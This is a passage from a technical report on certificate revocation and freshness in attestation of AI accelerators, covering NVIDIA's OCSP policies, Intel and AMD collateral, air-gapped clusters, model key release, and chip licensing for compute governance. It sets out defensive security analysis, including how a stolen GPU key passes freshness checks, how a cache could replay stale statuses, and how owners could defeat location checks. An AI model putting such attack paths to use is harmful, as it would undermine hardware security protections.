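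The two kinds also differ in how long they last. In a sample result published by Intel (2026), the device chain expires in the year 9999, effectively never, while the driver's measurement chain expires in December 2027 and the firmware's in October 2027. Verifiers will therefore eventually stop accepting an old driver's measurements even if NVIDIA does nothing, but only revocation can stop them from accepting a stolen device key.

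An IETF wiki page examines a certificate for signing reference measurements for NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network card, valid from January 2025 to the end of 2039. The certificate contains addresses for both OCSP and a CRL, so NVIDIA publishes revocation lists for at least some of its products. A verifier could download the list in advance to check these certificates offline.

### The default policy and its exceptions

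NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy* describes the settings in the company's attestation software. By default, the verifier requires an OCSP status of "good" and a nonce in the response that matches the one in its request. A missing response can't meet either condition, so the default amounts to hard-fail.

Requiring a nonce is also stricter than the general OCSP rules, which let a verifier accept a response without one. NVIDIA can require nonces because it controls both the responder and the verifier's software.

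NVIDIA must sign a new response for every request. One GPU attestation involves at least three certificate chains, for the device, the driver and the firmware. If a data center restarted 10,000 GPUs, its verifiers would need at least 30,000 new signatures from NVIDIA. Most of these would repeat the same information, since thousands of GPUs may run the same driver and firmware. A cache could serve the repeated responses, but each GPU would still need a separate response for its own identity certificate.

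Verifiers can turn the nonce check off for this reason. NVIDIA offers the setting for "high-performance use cases that rely on cached OCSP responses" and strongly recommends using OCSP over HTTPS with it, which it describes as a partial protection against replay. HTTPS prevents someone on the network from swapping in an old response, but it doesn't help if the server is itself a cache with an old response. The certificate on the IETF's page lists an unencrypted HTTP address for OCSP, so a program that uses that address won't get even the partial protection.

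Another setting controls whether the verifier allows "certificate hold", a reason code that issuers normally use to suspend a certificate temporarily. NVIDIA uses it to mark early-access drivers and firmware. The measurement certificates for this software count as revoked, so the default policy rejects them, but a developer testing the software can tell the verifier to allow holds. The result then includes a warning, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the contents of attestation results.

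Using revocation as a label for test software seems a little risky. The operator of a test system might turn the exception on and forget to turn it off when the system goes into production. If NVIDIA later put a certificate on hold while it investigated a suspected theft, the system's verifier might treat the certificate as belonging to early-access software. NVIDIA mentions only measurement certificates when it describes the exception, so a hold on a device certificate may still cause a failure.

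### How old an accepted answer can be

If the nonce check is on, a "good" status is as recent as the responder's own records; otherwise, its age depends on how long responses stay valid. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* includes a sample response signed on 11 September 2024, with a nextUpdate 24 hours later.

That sample is a single response more than two years old. Its issuer's key belongs to an NVIDIA authority named "Reference Value", so the response is about a certificate that signs measurements, not one that identifies a GPU. NVIDIA may use a different period for device certificates and may have changed the period since 2024. An operator who plans to rely on cached responses should request a current one for each kind of certificate and read the dates.

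The command that produced the sample is fine for inspecting a response but not for making security decisions, because it makes the OCSP tool in the OpenSSL encryption library omit the nonce and skip verifying the response. A production script that used it would accept a forged "good" from anyone on the network path.

The sample also contains the responder's own certificate, which was valid for three years, until 31 October 2026. NVIDIA marked it so that verifiers don't check whether it has been revoked, but didn't give it the short life that Ito and colleagues recommend for certificates marked this way. A thief who stole the responder's key early on could therefore have signed "good" responses for that issuer's certificates until last October. The nonce check would not have prevented this, because the thief could have copied each new nonce into a response. The certificate has now expired,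 so NVIDIA must have replaced it if the service still answers for those certificates. It matters as much as the 24 hours whether the new one has a shorter life.

NVIDIA's software can cache responses. The operator sets a maximum storage time, and NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* specifies that the cache keeps each response for that long or until nextUpdate, whichever comes first. A careless setting therefore can't keep a response past the nextUpdate time that NVIDIA put in it. For example, if a response valid for 24 hours is fetched at 9:00, just after signing, it leaves the cache at 15:00 under a six-hour maximum and at 9:00 the next day under a one-week maximum.

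The key server, however, can't see how old the response was. In the current version of the results format, NVIDIA reports these facts about each of the three certificate chains:

- The expiry date of the certificate
- Whether the certificate is valid, expired, invalid or revoked
- The OCSP status
- Whether the nonces matched
- Whether the response had a valid signature from a trusted responder
- The reason for any revocation

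The format has no field for thisUpdate or nextUpdate. Matching nonces show the key server that the responder signed its answers during the attestation. Without a match, the result looks the same whether a response was a minute old or almost 24 hours old. The previous version of the format gave only a single true or false for the whole device chain, so a key server that still uses it can't determine whether the verifier checked a nonce.

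Intel's sample result expires five minutes after Intel signs it, which limits how long someone could reuse it. But this expiry doesn't limit how old a cached OCSP response could be when it is used to produce the result.

### When the OCSP service does not answer

NRAS refuses to vouch for a GPU when it can't get a status. NVIDIA lists a separate error code for each way in which an OCSP check can fail:

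| Code | What happened | What the relying party gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5001 | NRAS could not create the request or communicate with the OCSP service | An error and an empty claim |
| 5002 | The OCSP service answered "revoked" | An error and an empty claim |
| 5003 | The OCSP service answered "unknown" | An error and an empty claim |

This is a hard-fail check that records the cause, unlike the silent failures in browsers. The key server gets no usable result in any of the three cases, but the operator can see from the record whether to retry or investigate the GPU.

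The same failure can affect other companies' services. Intel Trust Authority is an online service that checks Intel processors and can include NVIDIA GPUs in the same result. It verifies the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS. If NRAS is unavailable or too slow, Intel returns an error instead of a token (its signed result). The customer then gets no result for the processor either, even if Intel has found nothing wrong with it. If the nonce expires during a long delay, the customer has to start again. Intel advises customers to build retries into their software.

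Intel also offers a local GPU verifier in place of the call to NRAS. This removes one online service, but the local verifier still needs reference measurements and OCSP responses from NVIDIA.

NVIDIA recommends the same strictness to companies that build their own key servers. In its reference design, the key server is part of Trustee, a program that checks evidence and releases secrets. Trustee sends GPU evidence to NRAS by default, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* says the verifier supplies a new nonce and must reject old evidence and revoked supporting data before the key server releases the model's key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* adds that verification must fail if revocation data is missing or has expired. Before putting the system into service, operators are supposed to try attesting with expired data and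 confirm that the key server releases no key.

These documents describe how a correctly built system should behave, not measurements of how deployed systems behave. The two can differ, as the history of Must-Staple shows. No study seems to have tested accelerator verifiers the way Liu and colleagues tested browsers.

The design also checks revocation when a workload starts and attests to get its key. If NVIDIA revokes the GPU's certificate an hour later, the workload already has the key, and the revocation takes effect only when something, such as a restart, makes the workload attest again.

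Every start depends on the OCSP service, so its reliability matters. NVIDIA's service level agreement covers its attestation services for customers with a commercial license (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA checks availability every 15 minutes and ignores any shorter outage, although a customer who tried to start a GPU workload during one might have to wait. Customers who reach NRAS through Intel without an NVIDIA key get no guarantee of service, and NRAS may limit their requests.

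A version mismatch can also cause an outage. In August 2025, NVIDIA changed how programs present their access key to the OCSP service, and the change was incompatible with older software. Even when the service is working, it could refuse a verifier that uses an access key and hasn't been updated. The verifier's operator probably couldn't tell this from any other failed OCSP query.

### Attestation on an isolated site

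Hard-fail is especially awkward for sites with no internet connection. One user set up an H200 GPU with an Intel processor on an isolated network and ran NVIDIA's local verifier, expecting it to work offline. The OCSP request timed out and attestation failed. The user then found that the local verifier still needed two of NVIDIA's online services.

NVIDIA offers such sites Trust Outpost, a program that customers run on their own premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as a cache for reference measurements and OCSP data, and recommends it for air-gapped systems and organizations that must keep their data in a particular place. Access requires an agreement with NVIDIA.

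A cache can help a site whose GPUs are isolated but which has one machine that can reach the internet. It's less clear how it would work at a site with no connection. NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* tells customers to give the program a key for authenticating to NVIDIA's attestation services, so the program is evidently meant to contact them. If that contact stops, the cache can serve only the responses it has already stored. If those are like the one from September 2024, the isolated GPUs could keep attesting for only about a day. The site would also have to turn off the nonce check, which stored responses can't pass.

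The reference measurements are easier to store. They don't change for a given driver version, so a site can keep its copies for as long as the certificates behind them remain valid. But NVIDIA gives little guidance on when to fetch new ones. When IETF contributors queried the measurement service in April 2025, its reply had no caching instructions, so each client had to apply its own rule. The reply did include the date of the last update, which a client could compare with its stored copy.

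A customer request on NVIDIA's code repository, *[Feature Request] Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, points out that every workload has to call NRAS when it starts, which adds delay and makes NRAS a point of failure. It asks NVIDIA to recommend how often to refresh stored revocation data, and who should control the cache so that nobody can use it to supply old lists. A copy from April 2026 shows no reply.

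Who controls the cache matters more here than in most other settings, because confidential computing is meant to protect customers from a dishonest cloud provider. Gu and colleagues include malicious cloud administrators among the attackers the system must withstand. But the cloud provider may well run the cache, and a dishonest provider could replay an old "good" response until nextUpdate to any customer who has turned off the nonce check.

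NVIDIA deals with this partly through contracts. Its product terms of September 2026 require companies that cache its attestation data while serving their own customers to tell those customers promptly about revocations and explain how to fix any resulting security problem. The companies must also publish how often they cache the data and state that NVIDIA may update it more often. The terms set no maximum interval, so a provider that refreshed its cache once a month could comply with the publication rule by disclosing that interval. The terms also forbid providers from preventing customers from using NVIDIA's services directly, which is probably more useful to a customer who distrusts the provider.

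Querying NVIDIA directly reduces a customer's privacy. NVIDIA reserves the right to collect the customer's IP address and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, and says it will delete the data when it is no longer needed. A company that doesn't want NVIDIA to know which GPUs it uses, or when it starts them, has a reason to prefer a cache that it controls.

### Intel's and AMD's processors

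An NVIDIA GPU can provide confidential computing only with a processor that can run a protected virtual machine, such as one with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's equivalent. A well-designed key server therefore checks the processor's attestation as well as the GPU's. Intel and AMD distribute revocation status differently from NVIDIA.

Intel publishes signed, dated files, known as collateral, that verifiers download and store. They include CRLs for the processors' certificates and a list of which firmware versions are up to date. Intel normally sets the firmware list's nextUpdate about 30 days after its issue date, so a verifier can use a stored copy for several weeks. If the collateral has expired, Intel's verification library reports this separately from the result of the signature checks, and whoever writes the calling program chooses between hard-fail and soft-fail.

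AMD also publishes CRLs for verifiers to download, along with a certificate for each processor's signing key. That key depends on both the chip and the firmware version, so a processor signs with a different key after a firmware update. A verifier can reject firmware older than a chosen version without relying on revocation, by checking the version numbers in the signed report. It still needs the CRL to find out about a compromised issuer.

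Dated files suit an isolated site much better than live queries. The user whose H200 failed to attest could, in principle, have brought in Intel's collateral on a memory stick and checked the processor for weeks without a connection, but the GPU in the same machine could not have passed NVIDIA's default policy without one. The drawback of dated files is that a revoked processor might pass until the next download, while NVIDIA's default would detect a revoked GPU at the next attestation.

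Intel's combined token uses both companies' methods. The sample token, dated June 2026, contains hashes of the CRLs that Intel used to check the processor. A relying party with its own copies of those lists could confirm which ones Intel used, but the hashes alone don't show how old the lists were.

In the sample, the service also treats problems with the GPUs and the processor differently. For the GPUs, every OCSP status is "good" and every nonce matches. The processor's firmware status is "OutOfDate", with a firmware date of May 2025 and references to six Intel security advisories. This means that the firmware was behind, not that Intel's collateral had expired. Intel still issued the token, but it would not have done so if NRAS had been unreachable.

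A key server therefore can't treat receiving a token as approval. Several of Intel's example policies check only the GPU results, and Intel explains that most of its examples are fragments to be combined into a complete policy. If a company used one of these GPU-only policies unchanged, it would release its model's key to the machine in the sample even though that machine's processor firmware is outdated.

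## What freshness a verifier of accelerators could demand

A key server can refuse an attestation because it is too old, even if every check in it passed. RFC 9334, the IETF's attestation architecture, leaves the age limit to the verifier's or relying party's policy, but it describes three ways to determine an attestation's age.

### Three ways to date a report

The device can put a timestamp in its report. If a GPU signs the report at 10:00:00 and the verifier checks it at 10:00:20, the report is 20 seconds old and falls within a one-minute limit. The limit must also allow for any difference between the two clocks. The IETF notes that many protected processing environments have no clock of their own and can't trust the clock outside them.

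A nonce avoids this problem because the verifier only has to time its own exchange. If it sent the nonce 20 seconds ago, the signature can't be older than that. The signed contents can still be older, because a device might record a measurement when it starts, store it until it has a connection, and then sign it together with a new nonce.

With epoch identifiers, the verifier doesn't have to keep track of a nonce for every device. A central distributor periodically sends the same identifier to all the devices and verifiers, and each device includes the latest one in its report. Messages take time to arrive, so a verifier should accept several recent identifiers. If a new one goes out every ten minutes and the verifier accepts the latest two, a report can be about 20 minutes old. An attacker who delays identifiers on their way to the verifier can make it accept even older reports, and the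 IETF warns that detecting lost or reordered messages doesn't prevent this.

Someone who has copied a GPU's private key to an ordinary computer can satisfy all three methods:

| Method | Who needs a clock | What the thief does |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The device and the verifier | Writes in the current time and signs |
| Nonce | The verifier, only to measure elapsed time | Signs the nonce on receiving it |
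| Epoch identifier | The distributor | Copies the latest identifier and signs |

RFC 9334 requires verifiers to check for revocation but gives no method for determining how old the revocation information is. Its appendix lists 11 events that a system might time, from the creation of a value in the report to the expiry of the verifier's result. The list does not include the signing of a revocation list or an OCSP response.

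The same methods would work for revocation status. An OCSP response already has a timestamp (thisUpdate) and can include a nonce. The heartbeats designed for cars resemble epoch identifiers. A verifier therefore needs two age limits, one for the device's report and one for the issuer's statement about the device.

The relying party may act some time after the verifier finishes, which adds to the age of the revocation status. If the verifier used an OCSP response that was 20 hours old and the verifier's result is valid for 12 hours, the relying party could act on a status that is 32 hours old. A relying party that wants a 24-hour limit must measure the age from thisUpdate to the moment it acts.

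### A list for ten million accelerators

Sending every verifier the full list of revoked accelerators would take very little data. Suppose a chip maker has ten million accelerators in use and has revoked 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000. NVIDIA's sample OCSP exchange identifies a certificate by an 8-byte serial number. At that length, 10,000 serial numbers take up 80 kB, and the entropy bound for the same information is about 14 kB. The table also shows a disaster in which the chip maker revokes half the fleet:

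| Encoding | 0.1 percent revoked | Half revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRL, at 37 bytes an entry | 370 kB | 185 MB |
| Plain 8-byte serial numbers | 80 kB | 40 MB |
| One bit for each numbered chip | 1.25 MB | 1.25 MB |
| Entropy bound | 14 kB | 1.25 MB |

Firefox users already download about 300 kB of revocation data a day. A data center that fetched the 80 kB list every hour would download 1.9 MB a day, and a 9,600-bit-per-second satellite link could deliver one copy in 67 seconds. In the disaster scenario, the chip maker might not need to list individual chips. If the same intermediate issuer had issued all their certificates, the chip maker could revoke that issuer's certificate with a single entry, provided that no unaffected chips depended on it.

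*Atlas* already distributes lists this way for household and industrial devices. Its backend periodically publishes a compressed filter of each vendor's revoked certificates. Local gateways subscribe to the filters, check each connecting device's certificate against them, and end the connection if the certificate is listed.

Web revocation lists stay short partly because certificates expire. An early certificate standard, reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, requires an issuer to list a revoked certificate only until it expires. But the certificates that identify the GPUs in Intel's sample result effectively never expire. The chip maker could eventually drop a revoked driver from its list, but never a revoked GPU. Even after the owner scrapped the GPU, removing its entry would be unsafe because a copy of the key might still exist.

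The list would still grow slowly. If the chip maker sold ten million accelerators a year and revoked 0.1 percent of them, the list would have 200,000 entries after 20 years, or 1.6 MB of plain serial numbers. Bandwidth is therefore a poor reason not to publish one.

Some issuers publish no revocation information for their certificates. The RFC Editor's *NoRevAvail for Public Key Certificates* (2024) describes factory-installed device certificates that never expire and that the issuer never revokes, and it defines an extension that marks certificates as having no revocation information. A relying party that demands a recent status has to refuse a device with such a certificate or find someone else to vouch for the device. NVIDIA's customers don't face this choice because NVIDIA provides certificate status through an OCSP service.

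### Five possible demands

The next table compares five rules a relying party could set. It uses the delays from the gateway example: three days to discover the theft, one to revoke the certificate, one to publish a list, and up to one more for a slow clock. The hand-delivered list is up to two days old when it arrives, and the next one arrives 31 days later, so its age limit is 33 days.

| Demand | Connection needed | Longest exposure | Effect of an outage on honest operators | Who must keep time |
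|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live status with a nonce | Verifier to issuer at every attestation | 4 days | New attestations fail at once | Nobody, apart from the verifier timing its request |
| Status under 24 hours old | Verifier or its cache to issuer, at least daily | 6 days | Attestations fail once the stored status is a day old | Verifier |
| Statement under a week old, carried by the device | Device or its host to issuer, at least weekly | 12 days | Attestations fail once the device's statement is a week old | Verifier |
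| List delivered monthly by hand | None, but someone must visit | 39 days | None from a short outage, but a missed visit stops attestation after 33 days | Verifier, with no network to correct its clock |
| None | None | No practical limit, if the certificate expires in 9999 | None | Nobody |

The live check shortens the exposure by only two days compared with the 24-hour limit, and one of those days is due to the slow clock. A verifier whose clock is accurate to within seconds would reduce the exposure in the second row to about five days.

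These differences also matter less if the theft takes longer to discover. If nobody noticed it for 60 days instead of three, the first four rows would become 61, 63, 69 and 96 days. The monthly list would then allow less than twice as much exposure as the live check, instead of almost ten times as much.

Early renewal makes issuer outages easier to survive. A cache that fetches a new 24-hour response every six hours can always last at least 18 hours without the issuer, and a device that renews a one-week statement daily can last six days. Renewing early doesn't lengthen the exposure, because the age limit stays the same. If all ten million accelerators fetched a new statement each day, the issuer would have to sign about 116 per second, far fewer than Let's Encrypt's OCSP service had to sign.

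The third row would require changes to current practice. The GPU's host computer, instead of the verifier, could fetch an OCSP response and staple it to the evidence, but NVIDIA would have to make its responses valid for a week.

A certificate that expires after a week could do the same job. The draft by Tschofenig and colleagues describes how an issuer can give a nonce to a device requesting a certificate, so that the evidence in its request is fresh. The issuer could then check the device's status each week before renewing the certificate. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the BlueField-3 network processor has room for customers' own certificate chains beside the factory one, so a customer could put the weekly certificate there.

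Because NVIDIA's current results omit thisUpdate, a key server has to trust whoever runs the verifier to enforce the 24-hour limit. A field with the oldest thisUpdate in each chain would let the key server check that the limit was met.

### Releasing a model key

An age limit matters only if the relying party can withhold something from a device that fails to meet it. An AI company that rents GPUs can withhold its model's decryption key, which stays under the company's control in NVIDIA's reference architecture.

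This company should demand live status with a nonce, as NVIDIA's default policy does. It needs the network anyway to deliver the key, and it can't take the key back afterwards. A company that can't wait out an OCSP outage could fall back to the 24-hour limit, which would lengthen its exposure slightly.

Once the company has released the model's key, it can no longer withhold that key to require a new attestation, though it may still have other things to withhold. It could encrypt each day's customer data with a new key and require another attestation before releasing that key. A revoked GPU would keep the model but could not read customer data from later days. The IETF likewise warns relying parties not to let a device keep using a connection for longer than they consider its attestation fresh.

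The company also needs to know who runs any cache that supplies the status. NVIDIA's planning documents differ on this. *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists the cache under network and storage, which belongs to the platform operator and its security team. *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* lists it under key-release services, which belong to the software provider and the authority that releases the key. The second arrangement is safer for the model's owner because the platform operator doesn't control the cache.

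NVIDIA recommends testing with expired data, but that test would not catch a cache replaying an old "good" response before it expires. A company that relies on a cache should also revoke a test certificate, replay the last "good" response, and measure how long the key server keeps accepting it.

### Running an isolated cluster

The operator of an air-gapped cluster, one with no connection to outside networks, can refuse to give work or data to a GPU that fails attestation. The operator has good reason to choose the freshness limit carefully, because its own machines stop if the limit is too short and its own data is at risk if the limit is too long.

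A monthly list would probably suit such a site, but the tools for it are missing. The verifier in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still depends on online services, and a stored OCSP response like NVIDIA's sample is valid for only a day. To support monthly deliveries, NVIDIA would need to publish a signed list of revoked GPUs that stays valid for at least 33 days, and its verifier would need to accept the list in place of OCSP responses.

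The operator can do part of the job itself. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes how an organization can certify its own machines, whose processors have protected areas for sensitive work:

1. An administrator checks the manufacturer's certificate for a machine's processor and reads the chip's identity number from it.
2. The organization puts this number in a certificate of its own and signs it.
3. A verifier checks the organization's certificate in addition to the usual attestation.
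4. When the organization sells or retires a machine, it adds the certificate to its own revocation list.

A verifier that requires the organization's certificate will reject a key stolen from anyone else's chip, even if the manufacturer doesn't know about the theft. This matters a great deal on an isolated site, because only chips the site has enrolled can cause trouble, and the operator knows when it sells one or sends it for repair. *TEE Anchor* also points out that the organization can revoke its own certificate faster than it can get the manufacturer to act. The organization's verifiers could receive the new revocation list over the local network within minutes.

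The manufacturer's list is still necessary, because the manufacturer may be the only one who knows that a whole production run has a flaw. The site could use a local list that is minutes old for its own changes, and a monthly list for information from outside.

The Open Compute Project, which publishes shared designs for data-center hardware, also provides for device certificates from issuers other than the manufacturer. Its specification includes "deactivation", which gives a device a new key pair by changing one of the inputs used to derive its key. The old certificate then no longer matches the device. This helps when a machine changes hands, but it can't stop someone who had already copied the old key, because the old certificate still matches the copy. Verifiers would need a revocation list or an expiry date to reject the old certificate.

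### Inspecting someone else's chips

An outside inspector, perhaps from a regulator or a treaty organization, might want to confirm that a company's accelerators are the ones it declared. Even at an isolated site, the inspector can easily get fresh revocation status by downloading the chip maker's 80 kB list on the morning of the visit and bringing it in, along with a clock and a source of nonces.

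The owner of a chip may also be the one who steals its private key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could defeat location checks. In these checks, a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the signer at most 1,000 kilometers away. But if the owner can read the chip's private key and load it onto another chip near the server, the second chip can answer while the first is somewhere else.

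Each reply is only milliseconds old, and the latest revocation list doesn't help, because the owner has no reason to report the theft. The discovery time in the formula for the exposure window therefore has no limit. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that location checks require keys that owners can't read. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear whether current chips can protect a key from physical attack.

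An inspector may also rely on old evidence that was designed to be reused. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how to audit private software inside protected hardware and produce a signed certificate of the result. The owner can show the certificate repeatedly, so it contains no nonce. If the manufacturer later finds a flaw in the hardware's firmware, it revokes the affected version, and certificates from machines that ran it no longer pass. The owner must then update the machine and repeat the audit. A year-old certificate may still be good, but the inspector must check it against recent revocation data to know.

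A chip that fails the inspector's check keeps running. The inspector can only report the failure, and a government might then fine the owner or stop further sales. Recent American proposals for tracking chips mostly work this way.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, recommends location checks based on response times, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It predicts that the checks will generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends that a single organization keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner. That organization would be well placed to publish a list of keys it no longer trusts.

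The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require a way to detect whether exported chips have gone to forbidden destinations. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA representatives told him the company could implement the measures. In November 2026, the bill was a candidate for inclusion in the annual defense bill.

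*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a security mechanism and gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide things, so the visits should be random or at very short notice. The objection also applies to attestation, because an owner with several days' warning could bring the declared chips back in time for the inspector to check them.

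None of the bill's options covers how a verifier would learn that a chip's key had been stolen. A location signal would depend on that key, so a rule requiring signals would also need to provide for revoking keys.

### Licenses that run out

Several proposals would require a chip to have a signed license from a regulator to run, or to run at full speed. Each license would cover a limited amount of time or computation. The regulator could then stop or slow an owner's chips by declining to issue a new one, just as an issuer can decline to renew a short-lived certificate.

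*Resourced Authority* (2026) separates granting a license from enforcing it. An online process occasionally decides whether to grant a license and, if so, signs one with a budget and an expiry date. The chip enforces the license locally and must not depend on reaching the regulator while running a model. A separate limit in the chip caps the budget that any license can grant.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed hardware design. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, that each control some essential operation. A block works as follows:

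1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, so it refuses to work.
2. It generates a random nonce, which the chip's owner sends to the authorizer, the body that grants licenses.
3. The authorizer signs a license for that nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and the block stops when none is left.

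Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. Under this design, a chip that receives no messages uses up its allowance and stops, so a smuggler cannot keep it running by blocking them.

The block counts operations instead of days, so it needs no clock. The license therefore limits how much a diverted chip can compute, but not for how long. An allowance that lasts a week at full load would last two weeks at half load. A power cut resets the allowance to zero, so an honest owner needs new licenses before the chip can work again.

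Petrie suggests making licenses valid for a period such as several days so that chips can survive network failures, and carrying nonces and licenses on storage devices in an emergency. A revocation list only has to be brought in, but here the nonces must also be carried out before the licenses can be brought back. If each chip had 1,000 blocks, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce 160 MB of nonces. With a typical 64-byte signature for each license, the courier would bring back at least 640 MB. That fits easily on a memory stick, but two trips a week would burden a remote site.

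Petrie proposes monthly instead of daily licenses for one alternative block design that uses no cryptography. Each license reveals some of the secret bits stored in the block, so issuing fewer licenses reduces the storage needed. The monthly interval therefore reflects a storage limit, not a judgment about how long a diverted chip should keep working.

Other proposals from 2025 say more about who should grant licenses than about how long they should last. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests time-limited licenses, which the authority effectively revokes by refusing to renew them. It acknowledges that requiring a license for all use would amount to a remote off-switch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls this a pause button, which governments could use to halt large training runs after the chips were in place. Renewal could depend on the current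 level of risk or on an owner's compliance with safety rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would also allow renewal to depend on reports of a chip's activity or location. It says firmware updates might add licensing to existing chips, but that such licensing would be very unlikely to withstand a state.

O'Gara and colleagues come closest to discussing the offline period. They note that smaller licenses would force owners to renew more often, which has drawbacks and benefits, and they leave the right size open. They also ask how location checks could work in data centers that stay disconnected for security. In their licensing design, a chip rejects any license with a lower number than the last one it used, so an owner can't reuse an old one.

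The offline period would have to balance the same two harms as the age limit on a revocation list. A 30-day license would let an isolated but honest cluster work for a month between deliveries, but it would also let a stolen cluster work for up to a month after the authority stopped renewing it. The authority could set different periods for different owners, perhaps a month for a site that inspectors visit and a few days for a site they can't visit.

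Licensing also creates a new key to steal, the one that signs licenses. *Resourced Authority* locates the authority's power in that key, and anyone who stole it could issue licenses to every chip that trusts it. Petrie's main design stores no secret in the chip, so an owner has nothing to extract there. To protect signing keys, Petrie recommends keeping them in secure hardware, requiring several parties to sign each license, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

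These measures make theft harder and limit the damage, but they don't let a chip stop trusting a stolen key. The chip is now the verifier, and Petrie would build the authorizer's public key permanently into its circuits to prevent tampering. If thieves obtained enough signing keys to issue licenses for one batch, the chips in that batch would accept the thieves' licenses even after the authorizer announced the theft.
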